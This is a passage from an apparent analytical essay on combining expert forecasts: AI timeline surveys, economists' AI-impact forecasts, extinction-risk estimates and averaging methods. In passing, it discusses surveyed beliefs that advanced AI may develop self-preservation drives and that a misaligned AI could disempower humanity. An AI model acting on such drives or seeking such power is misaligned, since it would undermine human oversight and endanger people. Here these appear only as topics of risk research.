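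For all five outcomes that the paper splits this way, disagreement made up a larger share of the economists' uncertainty in forecasts for 2050 than in those for 2030. Its share also grew with the horizon in Zarnowitz and Lambros's data. The economists' figures range from 7% for household income in 2030 to 40% for participation in 2050.

Disagreement's share of the variance also depended on who answered. For participation in 2050, it was 26% among superforecasters and 62% among the AI experts. The AI experts' total standard deviation was almost the same as the economists' (6.9 points versus 6.7), but more of their variance came from differences between people who were each fairly confident.

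### What the medians hide in the rapid scenario

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% in 2050, and the middle half of the economists' medians ran from 3.0% to 4.5%. A normal curve fitted to these figures puts the chance of growth above 8.4% at roughly 1 in 200,000, while the pooled distribution puts it at 1 in 10. The curve is too narrow partly because it leaves out a few economists whose medians are far above the rest. The paper's variances imply that including them gives the disagreement a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, but a normal curve that wide still puts the chance at only about 0.3%.

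The raw answers show the same thing without any fitted curves. Three quarters of the economists' median forecasts were 4.5% or lower, yet half of the economists gave at least a 10% chance that growth would be 7% or more, and a quarter gave at least a 10% chance that it would be 10% or more.

The spread of the medians captures more of the uncertainty about labor force participation. The median economist expected participation of 55% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and the middle half of the medians ran from 50% to 60%. A normal curve fitted to those figures gives about a 9% chance of participation below 45%. The paper gives the pooled probability as 14.3% in the text and 14.7% in a chart, although the pooled forecast's 10th percentile, 44.8%, implies a probability only slightly above 10%. Participation has not been below 60% for a full year since the 1960s, and Karger and colleagues note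 that a fall to around 45% would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

A published range can also reflect individual uncertainty but leave out disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives 80% ranges for 2050 under rapid progress of 1.0% to 7.0% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for participation. Each end of these ranges is the median of the economists' answers for that percentile, so the ranges describe a typical economist's uncertainty. The pool's 80% range for participation is wider, from 44.8% to 64.7%, because it includes economists whose ranges are higher or lower than the typical one.

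### How much depends on the method

The raw percentiles provide a rough check of the fitted curves. In a normal distribution, the middle half spans 1.35 standard deviations and the 80% range spans 2.56. Dividing the width of the middle half of the medians by 1.35 therefore estimates disagreement, and dividing the width of the typical economist's 80% range by 2.56 estimates individual uncertainty. The paper also reports answers from another group, 54 economists from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel who took a shorter version of the survey in February 2026.

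| Disagreement's share of the variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted curves | 16% | 40% |
| Raw percentiles, same survey | 29% | 31% |
| Raw percentiles, Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 8% | 66% |

In every row of the table, disagreement is the smaller part of economists' uncertainty about growth in 2030. The figure for participation is much less certain. Using quartiles, which ignore the size of outlying answers, nearly removes the contrast between the two outcomes in the main survey but increases it in the second panel. Because each group had fewer than 70 economists, many of whom answered in round numbers, the 40% could easily have been 30% or 60%.

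Leaving out the incoherent answers probably lowered disagreement's share of total uncertainty. Answers can be incoherent because their overall range is too narrow, so the excluded economists were probably more confident than the rest. The paper's text says that 11% to 21% of economists' distributions were excluded, depending on the question, but an appendix table gives about 6% to 16%, with 7% for growth in 2030. Even if 21% were excluded and every excluded economist was completely certain, putting them back would raise disagreement's share for growth in 2030 only from 16% to 20%, assuming their best guesses were spread like everyone else's.

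Karger and colleagues also limited the influence of extreme forecasts by treating growth above 10% as 10%, and participation below 45% as 45%. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a superforecaster who took part in a similar survey reports having predicted growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, with an 80% range from 11% to 85%. The cap would make this very unsure forecaster look nearly certain of 10% growth, and much closer to everyone else than they were. It therefore reduces both measured individual uncertainty and measured disagreement, so the pooled standard deviations for 2050 are too small for anyone who takes such outcomes seriously.

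The scenarios are ambiguous because they combine research, coding, creative work and robotics. Two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may be imagining different AI capabilities, and the split would treat the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, since the written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, with faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. Bayesian Investor agrees for 2030 but not for 2050, because the scenarios specify AI's abilities only up to 2030 and respondents could assume anything about the following twenty years. Some of the 40% for participation may therefore be disagreement about capabilities.

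None of this makes the pool a reliable forecast. Karger and colleagues say they built it to show the full variation in expert views, not to be calibrated, and they cite work showing that pooling calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one, typically with ranges that are too wide. There is also no record yet of how often these economists' own 80% ranges contain the truth.

The economists may also share an error. The survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to it. Bayesian Investor suspects the same and expects many of the forecasts to prove too cautious by a factor of about ten. If the data pulled everyone's median towards past values, it reduced disagreement while making the consensus less accurate. It could also have pulled in the 90th percentiles, in which case the pooled forecast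 gives too little probability to very fast growth.

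## What do median dates leave out of surveys on when advanced AI will arrive?

Karger and colleagues could separate disagreement among the economists from each economist's own uncertainty because the economists gave ranges as well as medians. Surveys on when advanced AI will arrive often don't collect enough information to do this. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the year by which artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a 50% chance of existing. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers had adopted it.

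The median of the 59 published answers was 2033. The middle half ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range from 2027 to 2045. An optional question asked for the year with a 25% chance, and the median of its 48 answers was 2030.

In an online discussion, one commenter objected that the survey results understated the uncertainty, citing January 2026 forecasts by two members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo's 10th-to-90th-percentile range for the arrival of superintelligence was 2027 to 2195, and Eli Lifland's was 2028 to 2165. Another commenter replied that these ranges came from a different kind of distribution, because each described one person's beliefs, while the survey had reported many people's medians.

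The reply was correct, but the survey's range is still unsuitable as a measure of uncertainty. Even the person with the latest median, 2045, thinks AGI is as likely to come after that year as before it.

### An illustration with two dates

The 25% dates allow a rough estimate of what the medians leave out. The survey's organisers did not make this calculation, and it depends on an assumed curve. Imagine a typical respondent whose 25% date is 2030 and whose 50% date is 2033. Counting from the start of 2026, these are 4 and 7 years away. Suppose that this person's beliefs follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of the waiting time and so has a long tail of late dates. In a bell curve the 25% point is 0.674 standard deviations below the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

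σ = ln(7/4) / 0.674 = 0.83

The year 2045 is 19 years away, which is ln(19/7) / 0.83 = 1.2 standard deviations above the median on a log scale. The probability of a later date is therefore 11%.

The middle half of the medians runs from 5 to 10 years away, so by the same method the standard deviation of their logarithms is 0.51. If all the respondents are as unsure as the typical one, the law of total variance gives the pooled forecast a standard deviation of √(0.83² + 0.51²), or 0.98, on the same logarithmic scale.

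| Method | Chance of AGI after 2045 |
|---|---|
| Counting the 59 medians | 0% |
| Curve fitted to the spread of the medians | 3% |
| Typical respondent's own distribution | 11% |
| Pool of 59 such distributions | 15% |

On this logarithmic scale, disagreement makes up 28% of the pooled variance. The 11% is only a rough estimate because it comes from two dates in the earlier half of the distribution, which may have come from different people. A gamma distribution, another skewed curve that researchers often use for waiting times, has a thinner tail and puts only 6% of the probability after 2045 when fitted to the same two dates. Asking for a 75% or 90% date would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

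### Two forecasters and their ranges

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published enough about their beliefs to make the comparison without assuming a curve. One milestone they forecast is the automated coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives Lifland's 10th percentile for this milestone as mid-2027, his median as mid-2032 and his 90th percentile as 2085. Kokotajlo's median at the time was late 2029, according to the Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The two medians were less than three years apart, while Lifland's 80% range was more than 57 years wide.

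A lognormal curve through Lifland's 10th percentile and median would put the 90th percentile at about 2054, and a gamma curve would put it at about 2044. Lifland's own 90th percentile was decades later than either. A standard curve fitted to the early part of someone's distribution can therefore miss much of the tail.

The group uses "AGI" for a harder milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for it was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The upper end of such a range is rough even for the person who gives it. At the end of December 2025, Kokotajlo had given a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050, which would put the 90th percentile, the upper end of an 80% range, before that year.

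Kokotajlo's distribution also shows that a forecast can look earlier or later depending on which single number the forecaster reports. Its mode, or most likely year, was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that several newspapers compared the group's old modal year, 2027, with later medians. Part of the delay they reported was only the difference between a mode and a median. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

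Those two medians had been about thirty years apart in 2021, when Kokotajlo's was 2029 and Lifland's was 2060. By April 2025 the gap was three years. Both medians moved two to four years later over the following nine months, so the smaller gap was not a sign that the date was becoming certain. They then moved earlier, and by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Both forecasters had used the same data to raise their estimates of how quickly the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was growing.

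### The revision of November 2026

On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much closer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given the earliest date, with a 50% chance before 2029. The forecasters also give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

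Kokotajlo's and Lifland's earlier individual ranges allowed for the new forecast, though the gap between their medians would have almost excluded it. A normal curve fitted to the two January medians for TED-AI would have given an arrival before 2028 a chance of less than 1%. Kokotajlo's own distribution gave it at least 10%, because the 10th percentile fell in 2027. Lifland had given even the automated coder only a 10% chance by mid-2027, and an AI that takes over all AI research must also be able to code. An AI researcher in 2027 was therefore in the early tail of Lifland's distribution, but not outside it. This doesn't show that the new dates are right, since the milestones have not yet arrived.

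The main reason for the change was a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a factor that high in November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's model-based distribution, the fastest of the group's.

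Yet in August, Kokotajlo had become slightly more confident because different methods agreed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes how the group extrapolated three trends to predict when the automated coder would arrive: the length of coding tasks AI can complete, the speed-up AI gives to programmers, and AI companies' revenue. With Kokotajlo's settings, all three gave nearly the same date. But Kokotajlo had guessed the settings for all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have subconsciously chosen values that fit their existing views. Three methods with settings guessed by one person can easily share an error. Brendan Halstead, a third author, instead widened the model's forecast. The model gave the automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for what the model might have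 missed.

The November forecast also draws on several methods, whose central dates for the AI researcher run from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of them use METR's estimate of the overall speed-up or Anthropic's reports about its own work. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and if its estimate is too high, that one error makes several of these dates too early. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. Mowshowitz's median cannot be much later than the group's, but the paper explicitly warns against plans that fail if 2027 passes without the milestone.

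### Acting on a wide range

The philosopher Toby Ord argued earlier in 2026 that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His first reason is that well-informed people from several fields give very different dates, so anyone with a narrow range must assume that those outside it are very unlikely to know better. His second is that many of these people give wide ranges themselves. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each published a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the distributions overlapped a great deal, and Ord suggests that simply mixing the three would be a reasonable choice.

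Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. The milestone is AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord thinks a single year is a poor summary of such a distribution, because most people who hear "four years" will understand something like three to five. To show what planners miss when they rely on a median, Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution for TED-AI by American presidential terms. It gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. On these figures, a government that prepared only for the likeliest term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

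Wide ranges also affect what individuals should work on. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact and gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. That figure is sensitive to the distribution used. Under the November forecasts, which concern a somewhat different milestone and assume no slowdown, the chance of being too late would already be 35% to 65% by the start of 2028.

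Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted that the distribution should be wide but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research and development about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. This distribution is also wide, since a lognormal curve through these two points gives about a 9% chance that automation takes more than twenty years. Greenblatt and Ord disagree about where effort does the most good. Greenblatt thinks it does more good if AI arrives soon, because fewer people are working on the problem now, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little. Greenblatt also thinks that work aimed at short timelines tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. Ord grants that early work has extra value because the field is still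 neglected, but argues that organisations, research fields and books can grow in value for years, sometimes enough to make up for the risk of finishing too late.

If forecasters followed Ord's first argument, each would give more weight to the others' views, so their distributions would widen and their medians would move closer together. Anyone who measured uncertainty by disagreement would wrongly conclude that it had fallen, when each forecaster had become more uncertain. Reporting habits also affect published probabilities. To keep forecasters from copying one another, Greenblatt usually states numbers close to a personal view that gives little weight to other people's opinions. Giving those opinions more weight makes Greenblatt's distribution a bit wider and its median later.

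### When the best guesses themselves are far apart

Medians are not always close together. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some researchers named the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and others gave the probability that it would arrive by each of three stated years. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through all three points, and it will fit a forecast with a long tail like Lifland's poorly.

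After the February 2026 results appeared, the commenter who had cited Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted the objection and compared medians with medians instead. Half of the AI researchers' medians for full automation fell between about 2045 and some date after 2120, a span of at least 75 years, compared with five years among the summit's attendees. If each researcher were as unsure as the typical attendee in the earlier illustration, disagreement would make up at least 64% of the pooled variance on the logarithmic scale, rather than 28%. In a survey like this, the spread of the medians captures most of the uncertainty but leaves out a substantial part.

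But some of this uncertainty came from how the question was worded. According to the AI Futures Project, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all human occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first, yet the gap was 69 years. The AI Futures Project also reports that researchers asked to name years gave hugely different answers from those asked for probabilities, and it concludes that most experts have not thought much about forecasting AGI. Wording can therefore produce an error that respondents share, which was visible here only because Grace and colleagues asked the question in more than one way.

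### Who answers, and what they think the question is

The 2023 and 2026 surveys used different respondents and definitions, and were more than two years apart. One commenter attributed the narrower spread in 2026 to the definition, which required AI to automate 90% of roles instead of all of them. The commenter who had compared the two surveys thought the choice of respondents explained most of it. We can't tell from the results how much each difference contributed, but the choice of respondents alone could have a large effect.

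Suppose nine forecasters have medians at five-year intervals from 2030 to 2070, and each has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 years. The standard deviation of their medians is 12.9 years, and disagreement makes up 43% of the pooled variance. If the survey includes only the three forecasters with the earliest medians, the standard deviation of the medians falls to 4.1 years and disagreement's share falls to 7%, although each of the three is as unsure as before. The average date also moves from 2050 to 2035.

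The summit probably selected its guests in this way without anyone intending it, because people who expect AGI to be very distant have less reason to make a career of working on its dangers. Attendees' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and critics of the survey noted that other groups concerned about AI were poorly represented. People in such a group can also influence one another. The AI Futures Project reports that in 2021 Lifland expected people in AI safety to be biased towards short timelines, or selected for them. In 2024 Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035, and Lifland recalls that this was at least partly the result of spending time around people with earlier dates. Those people may have had good arguments, but once one forecaster has moved towards another, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached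 the same date separately.

Different readings of a question have the opposite effect, because they spread out the answers of people who agree. Several attendees said they would have given earlier dates if the 90% of roles had not included manual work, and one put the difference at one to three years. If half of the respondents had overlooked the manual jobs and so answered three years earlier than the rest, that alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.5 years, which would account for about a sixth of the variance implied by the middle half of the answers.

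Even close colleagues can answer different questions. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Some authors had explicitly assumed that nobody would slow it, though the group's documentation implied the reverse. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* specifies that the dates now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so some of the change since January may come from a change in the question. Mowshowitz lists other events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, such as AI's first large effects on the physical world or the point after which human decisions no longer matter. The gap between one forecaster's dates for different events can be as large as a disagreement between forecasters about the same event. In January, Lifland's medians for the automated coder and TED-AI were two and a half years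 apart, about the same as the gap between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians for the automated coder.

A careful definition and more varied respondents would make disagreement more informative, but the respondents could still all be wrong in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Although these groups disagreed, the average of their forecasts would have underestimated progress, and adding more superforecasters would have increased the error.

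## What does a spread of probabilities for a single event mean?

A date or a growth rate can take many values, so a best guess leaves out how unsure the forecaster is. But if an event either happens or doesn't, a forecaster who gives it a 25% chance has also given a 75% chance that it won't happen. That one number is the forecaster's full distribution, so a survey that collects only one probability per person still records all of each person's uncertainty about whether the event will happen.

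Suppose two people whom we trust equally give an event probabilities of 1% and 49%. The pooled probability is the average, 25%, and for a single bet this is the same as both of them saying 25%. A commenter on Froolow's *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), an essay about the chance of an AI catastrophe, illustrates this with a bet that wins $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't. On average, the bet gains $29 if the chance is 49% and loses $19 if it is 1%. The average of these two results is a gain of $5, the same as the expected gain at 25%.

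The law of total variance gives the same answer. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An outcome with probability p then has a variance of p(1 − p), and for several forecasters

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

If two people give an event probabilities of 1% and 49%, the total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.1299 is average individual uncertainty and 0.0576, or 31%, is disagreement. If both say 25%, the total is still 0.1875, but none of it is disagreement. When people forecast dates, moving their central estimates apart widens the pooled distribution. For a single yes-or-no event, the average probability fixes the total, so any increase in disagreement at the same average comes with an equal fall in average individual uncertainty. Adding "plus or minus 24 points" to a 25% forecast describes how far apart the opinions are, but gives no further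 information about whether the event will happen.

### When the same chance applies many times

The spread does matter when several events share one unknown chance. Suppose a new rocket will be launched ten times, with the same chance of failing each time. One engineer puts that chance at 1%, another at 49%, and we think they are equally likely to be right.

| Over ten launches | Chance is either 1% or 49% | Chance is known to be 25% |
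|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| At least one failure | 55% | 94% |
| Five or more failures | 30% | 8% |
| Standard deviation of the number of failures | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The split view makes both a perfect record and a disastrous one more likely. For n launches, the variance of the number of failures is n times the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), plus n² times the variance of the pᵢ. With one launch, this is the identity above. Disagreement accounts for 31% of the variance with one launch and 82% with ten, because an error about the shared chance affects every launch.

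Under the split view, each launch also changes the estimate for the next. If the first launch fails, the second engineer is probably right, and the chance that the next one fails rises from 25% to 48%. If it succeeds, the chance falls to 17%, and after ten successes it is about 1%. A chance known to be 25% stays at 25% whatever happens. Under the split view, finding out which engineer was right would also be worth up to $9.50 to someone offered the $80 bet on the first launch. They would accept only if the chance was 49%, which would raise their average gain from $5 to $14.50.

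But agreement on 25% doesn't show that the chance is known. Both engineers may believe that the rocket fails 49% of the time if a certain valve is faulty and 1% of the time if it is sound, and have no idea which is true. Each would then say 25% for the first launch, but the chance of at least one failure in ten would still be 55%. As with dates, their best guesses would not show the uncertainty they share.

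### The Fermi paradox

A galaxy is like a very long series of such launches. Its vast number of stars suggests that other civilisations should be common, which seems to conflict with the lack of any sign of them. This is the Fermi paradox. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the conflict comes from multiplying best guesses as if they were certain.

In a simplified example from Sandberg and colleagues, the chance that intelligent life arises at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If each factor is set to its best guess of 0.1, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The expected number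 of civilisations is still 100, because the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages, but every star shares the same factors, so intelligent life is rare everywhere if several of them are low.

For the real galaxy, researchers usually use the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate N, the expected number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way. Sandberg and colleagues calculated N in two ways. In one, they drew each factor at random from other researchers' published best guesses, treating disagreement among those guesses as uncertainty. In the other, they chose their own probability distribution for each factor, based on current scientific knowledge. They took N below 1 to mean that we are alone in the galaxy, and N below 10⁻¹⁰ to mean that we are alone in the observable universe.

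| | Published best guesses | Fuller distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of N | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median of N | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

Disagreement was enough to remove the paradox, since an outcome with a 30% chance shouldn't surprise anyone. But it gave the more extreme outcome only about a quarter of the probability that the fuller distributions did.

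Much of that gap depends on one factor, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. Sandberg and colleagues used a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude for the rate at which life starts. A critic re-ran the model with a range for this factor taken from the published guesses. The chance that we are alone in the galaxy was still about 50%, but the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was only 0.004%. Probabilities in the tail of a full distribution are therefore only as reliable as the reasons for its width.

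In the model, learning also changes the least certain factor most. Accounting for the failure to detect other civilisations raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy from 52% to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on which observations one counts. It lowers the median fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilisation falls by at most about half.

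### Estimates of extinction risk

Human extinction can happen only once. In the February 2026 survey, the median answer for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and all of them fell between 5% and 95%. Someone who trusts all the respondents equally should use the mean, 34%, as their own probability, and the wide range doesn't make that figure less suitable for a single bet.

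Part of the range comes from different readings of the question. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was considerably more likely. Another did not count a future in which people deliberately hand control to AIs that share many of their values.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced much lower figures. Hadshar gives median probabilities of 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts that AI will cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. The medians were 2.13% and 12% for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Individual answers varied far more. According to a commenter on the February 2026 results, the extinction forecasts ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven answers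 of zero.

The two groups had months to exchange arguments, so the gap isn't due to a lack of discussion. Nor does it come mainly from different views about when AGI will arrive. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, compared with nine times before. (The comparison is rough, because the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause.)

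### Mean, median or geometric mean

When answers differ this much, the choice of average can greatly change the headline probability. Besides the mean and the median, forecasters often use the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, they convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the n odds together, take the nth root and convert the result back into a probability. For 1% and 49%, the result is 9%.

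Suppose that five forecasters give 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 12% and 50%.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five answers | 13% | 3% | 1.7% |
| Lowest answer changed to 0.0001% | 13% | 3% | 0.7% |
| Highest answer changed to 90% | 21% | 3% | 2.7% |

The mean is the right figure for a bet if exactly one of the forecasters is right and each is equally likely to be right. Anyone who used 9% for the earlier pair would turn down the $80 bet, although it gains $5 on average. But one careless high answer can dominate the mean. In the example, the forecaster who says 50% contributes 10 of the mean's 13 percentage points.

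A careless answer hardly affects the median, so the median is a good choice when some respondents may have misread the question or mistyped a number. It also describes the typical respondent better. But it doesn't reflect how worried the more worried half are. If 51 people say 0.1% and 49 say 50%, the median is 0.1%, and a reader who sees only that figure won't know that almost half the group gave a much higher probability.

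The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters who have studied roughly the same evidence and made independent errors in weighing it, provided that those errors are about as likely to double the odds as to halve them. It gives the difference between 0.01% and 1% as much weight as a careful forecaster would, whereas that difference barely changes the arithmetic mean. Supporters of this method cite two large comparisons in which it was more accurate than the arithmetic mean and the median, though at least one supporter recommends the arithmetic mean when the forecasts rest on mutually exclusive assumptions. The method's weakness is that it depends heavily on very small probabilities, which people find hard to judge. A single forecast of zero makes the average zero, so the seven zeros in the tournament would have overridden every other forecast.

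The best average therefore depends on why people disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation.

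Those who knew less about AI safety research were more likely to hold the first view. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. The correlations were also weak. Familiarity with one central concept correlated at −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Reading a short passage about AI risk changed opinions little, if at all. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

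If the clusters are real, extinction estimates look more like forecasts from rival theories than noisy readings of the same evidence. That is a reason to combine them using the mean, but not a reason to give every theory equal weight.

### Dissolving AI Risk

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument for an AI catastrophe into six steps, all of which must happen, and multiplied their probabilities to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Froolow adapted the steps to ask about an out-of-control AI, assuming AGI exists, and surveyed 42 readers of websites where people often discuss AI risk. The steps included whether alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend) is hard, and whether a misaligned AI could gain enough power to disempower humanity.

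Froolow then used the method that Sandberg and colleagues had applied to published best guesses. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. Multiplying a typical answer for each step had given 18.7%. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that others had overestimated it by ignoring their uncertainty about the steps.

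Commenters pointed out that the ordinary mean of the 5,000 results was 9.65%. Because the computer picked the answers independently, this had to be close to the product of the mean answers for each step, which Froolow calculated as 9.74%. Uncertainty about the steps therefore did not lower the probability of catastrophe. The estimate fell from 18.7% to 1.6% because Froolow took the geometric mean of the odds over the final products instead of at each step. At each step, this mean is pulled toward very confident answers. For 99% and 50% it is 91%, while the ordinary mean is 74.5%. Over the final products, it is pulled toward the tiny ones. The 1.6% also conflicts with the rest of the distribution. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the results, and if that is the chance of living in such a world, those worlds alone add at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability.

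The method works for the Fermi paradox because Sandberg and colleagues wanted the chance that none of 100 billion stars has a civilisation. That depends on the whole distribution of the chance per star, which is assumed to be the same for all of them. The method doesn't work here because the probability of a catastrophe that can happen only once depends only on the mean of the distribution.

Mixing answers from different people caused a separate problem by lowering the mean. One commenter imagined a respondent who gives each of the six steps 10% and another who gives each step 99%. Their own totals are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If each step's answer is instead drawn at random from either person, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most combinations include several of the low answers. In the survey, when Froolow multiplied each person's own six answers, the mean was 17.3%,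 nearly twice as high as with mixed answers, though missing answers may explain some of the difference. Field's clusters are a reason to expect this, because someone who sees AI as a tool will tend to give low answers to several steps. The 1.6% also depended heavily on the lowest estimates, and rose to about 7% when Froolow removed the bottom tenth.

Other commenters objected to the model's structure. Because it requires every step to happen, one low answer makes the total low. A model with several separate routes to catastrophe would have the opposite bias, since one high answer would make the total high. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) argues that in a model with several layers of protection against AI catastrophe, the relationships between the layers make catastrophe more probable than it first appears to someone with no evidence either way.

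Froolow accepted that the choice between averages was debatable, but maintained that the distribution matters more than any average. In Froolow's example, a buyer is considering a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. The buyer then learns that an electrician named Smith wired some of the houses in the area. Those houses have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the others have a 1% chance. For the average to be 10%, the chance that Smith wired this house must be about 18%. The chance of at least one fire in five years is then 22%, compared with 41% if the risk is 10% every year whoever did the wiring. More importantly, the buyer should find out who wired the house, because only Smith's houses need rewiring.

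The example works because there is a fact to discover and the buyer knows how each answer would change the risk. A spread of survey answers doesn't supply such a fact. A commenter compared two people who both give humanity a 50% chance of survival. One thinks the outcome depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The other thinks alignment is either easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or hard, with a 1% chance. Research could resolve much of the second person's uncertainty but none of the first's, yet Froolow's simulation would treat their answers identically and show no spread.

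Froolow suggested that the missing fact might be whether people could contain a misaligned AI. That step best separated low-risk results from high-risk ones, so research on it might be especially valuable. But it also matters whether people can change the answer. Suppose that three quarters of experts think it will be almost impossible to build an aligned AGI, and a quarter think it will be easy. If they disagree about a fixed property of the technology, safety work may achieve little whoever is right. They may instead disagree about whether developers who can't afford a safety team will be able to build AGI, which governments could still influence.

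## How should forecasters' full distributions be combined?

The pooled distribution averages the probabilities that forecasters give to each outcome. Some other methods of combining distributions give extreme outcomes only a small fraction of the probability that pooling does. The right choice depends partly on whether the forecasters' ranges are wide enough. Often they are too narrow, a fault known as overprecision.

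### How often ranges contain the truth

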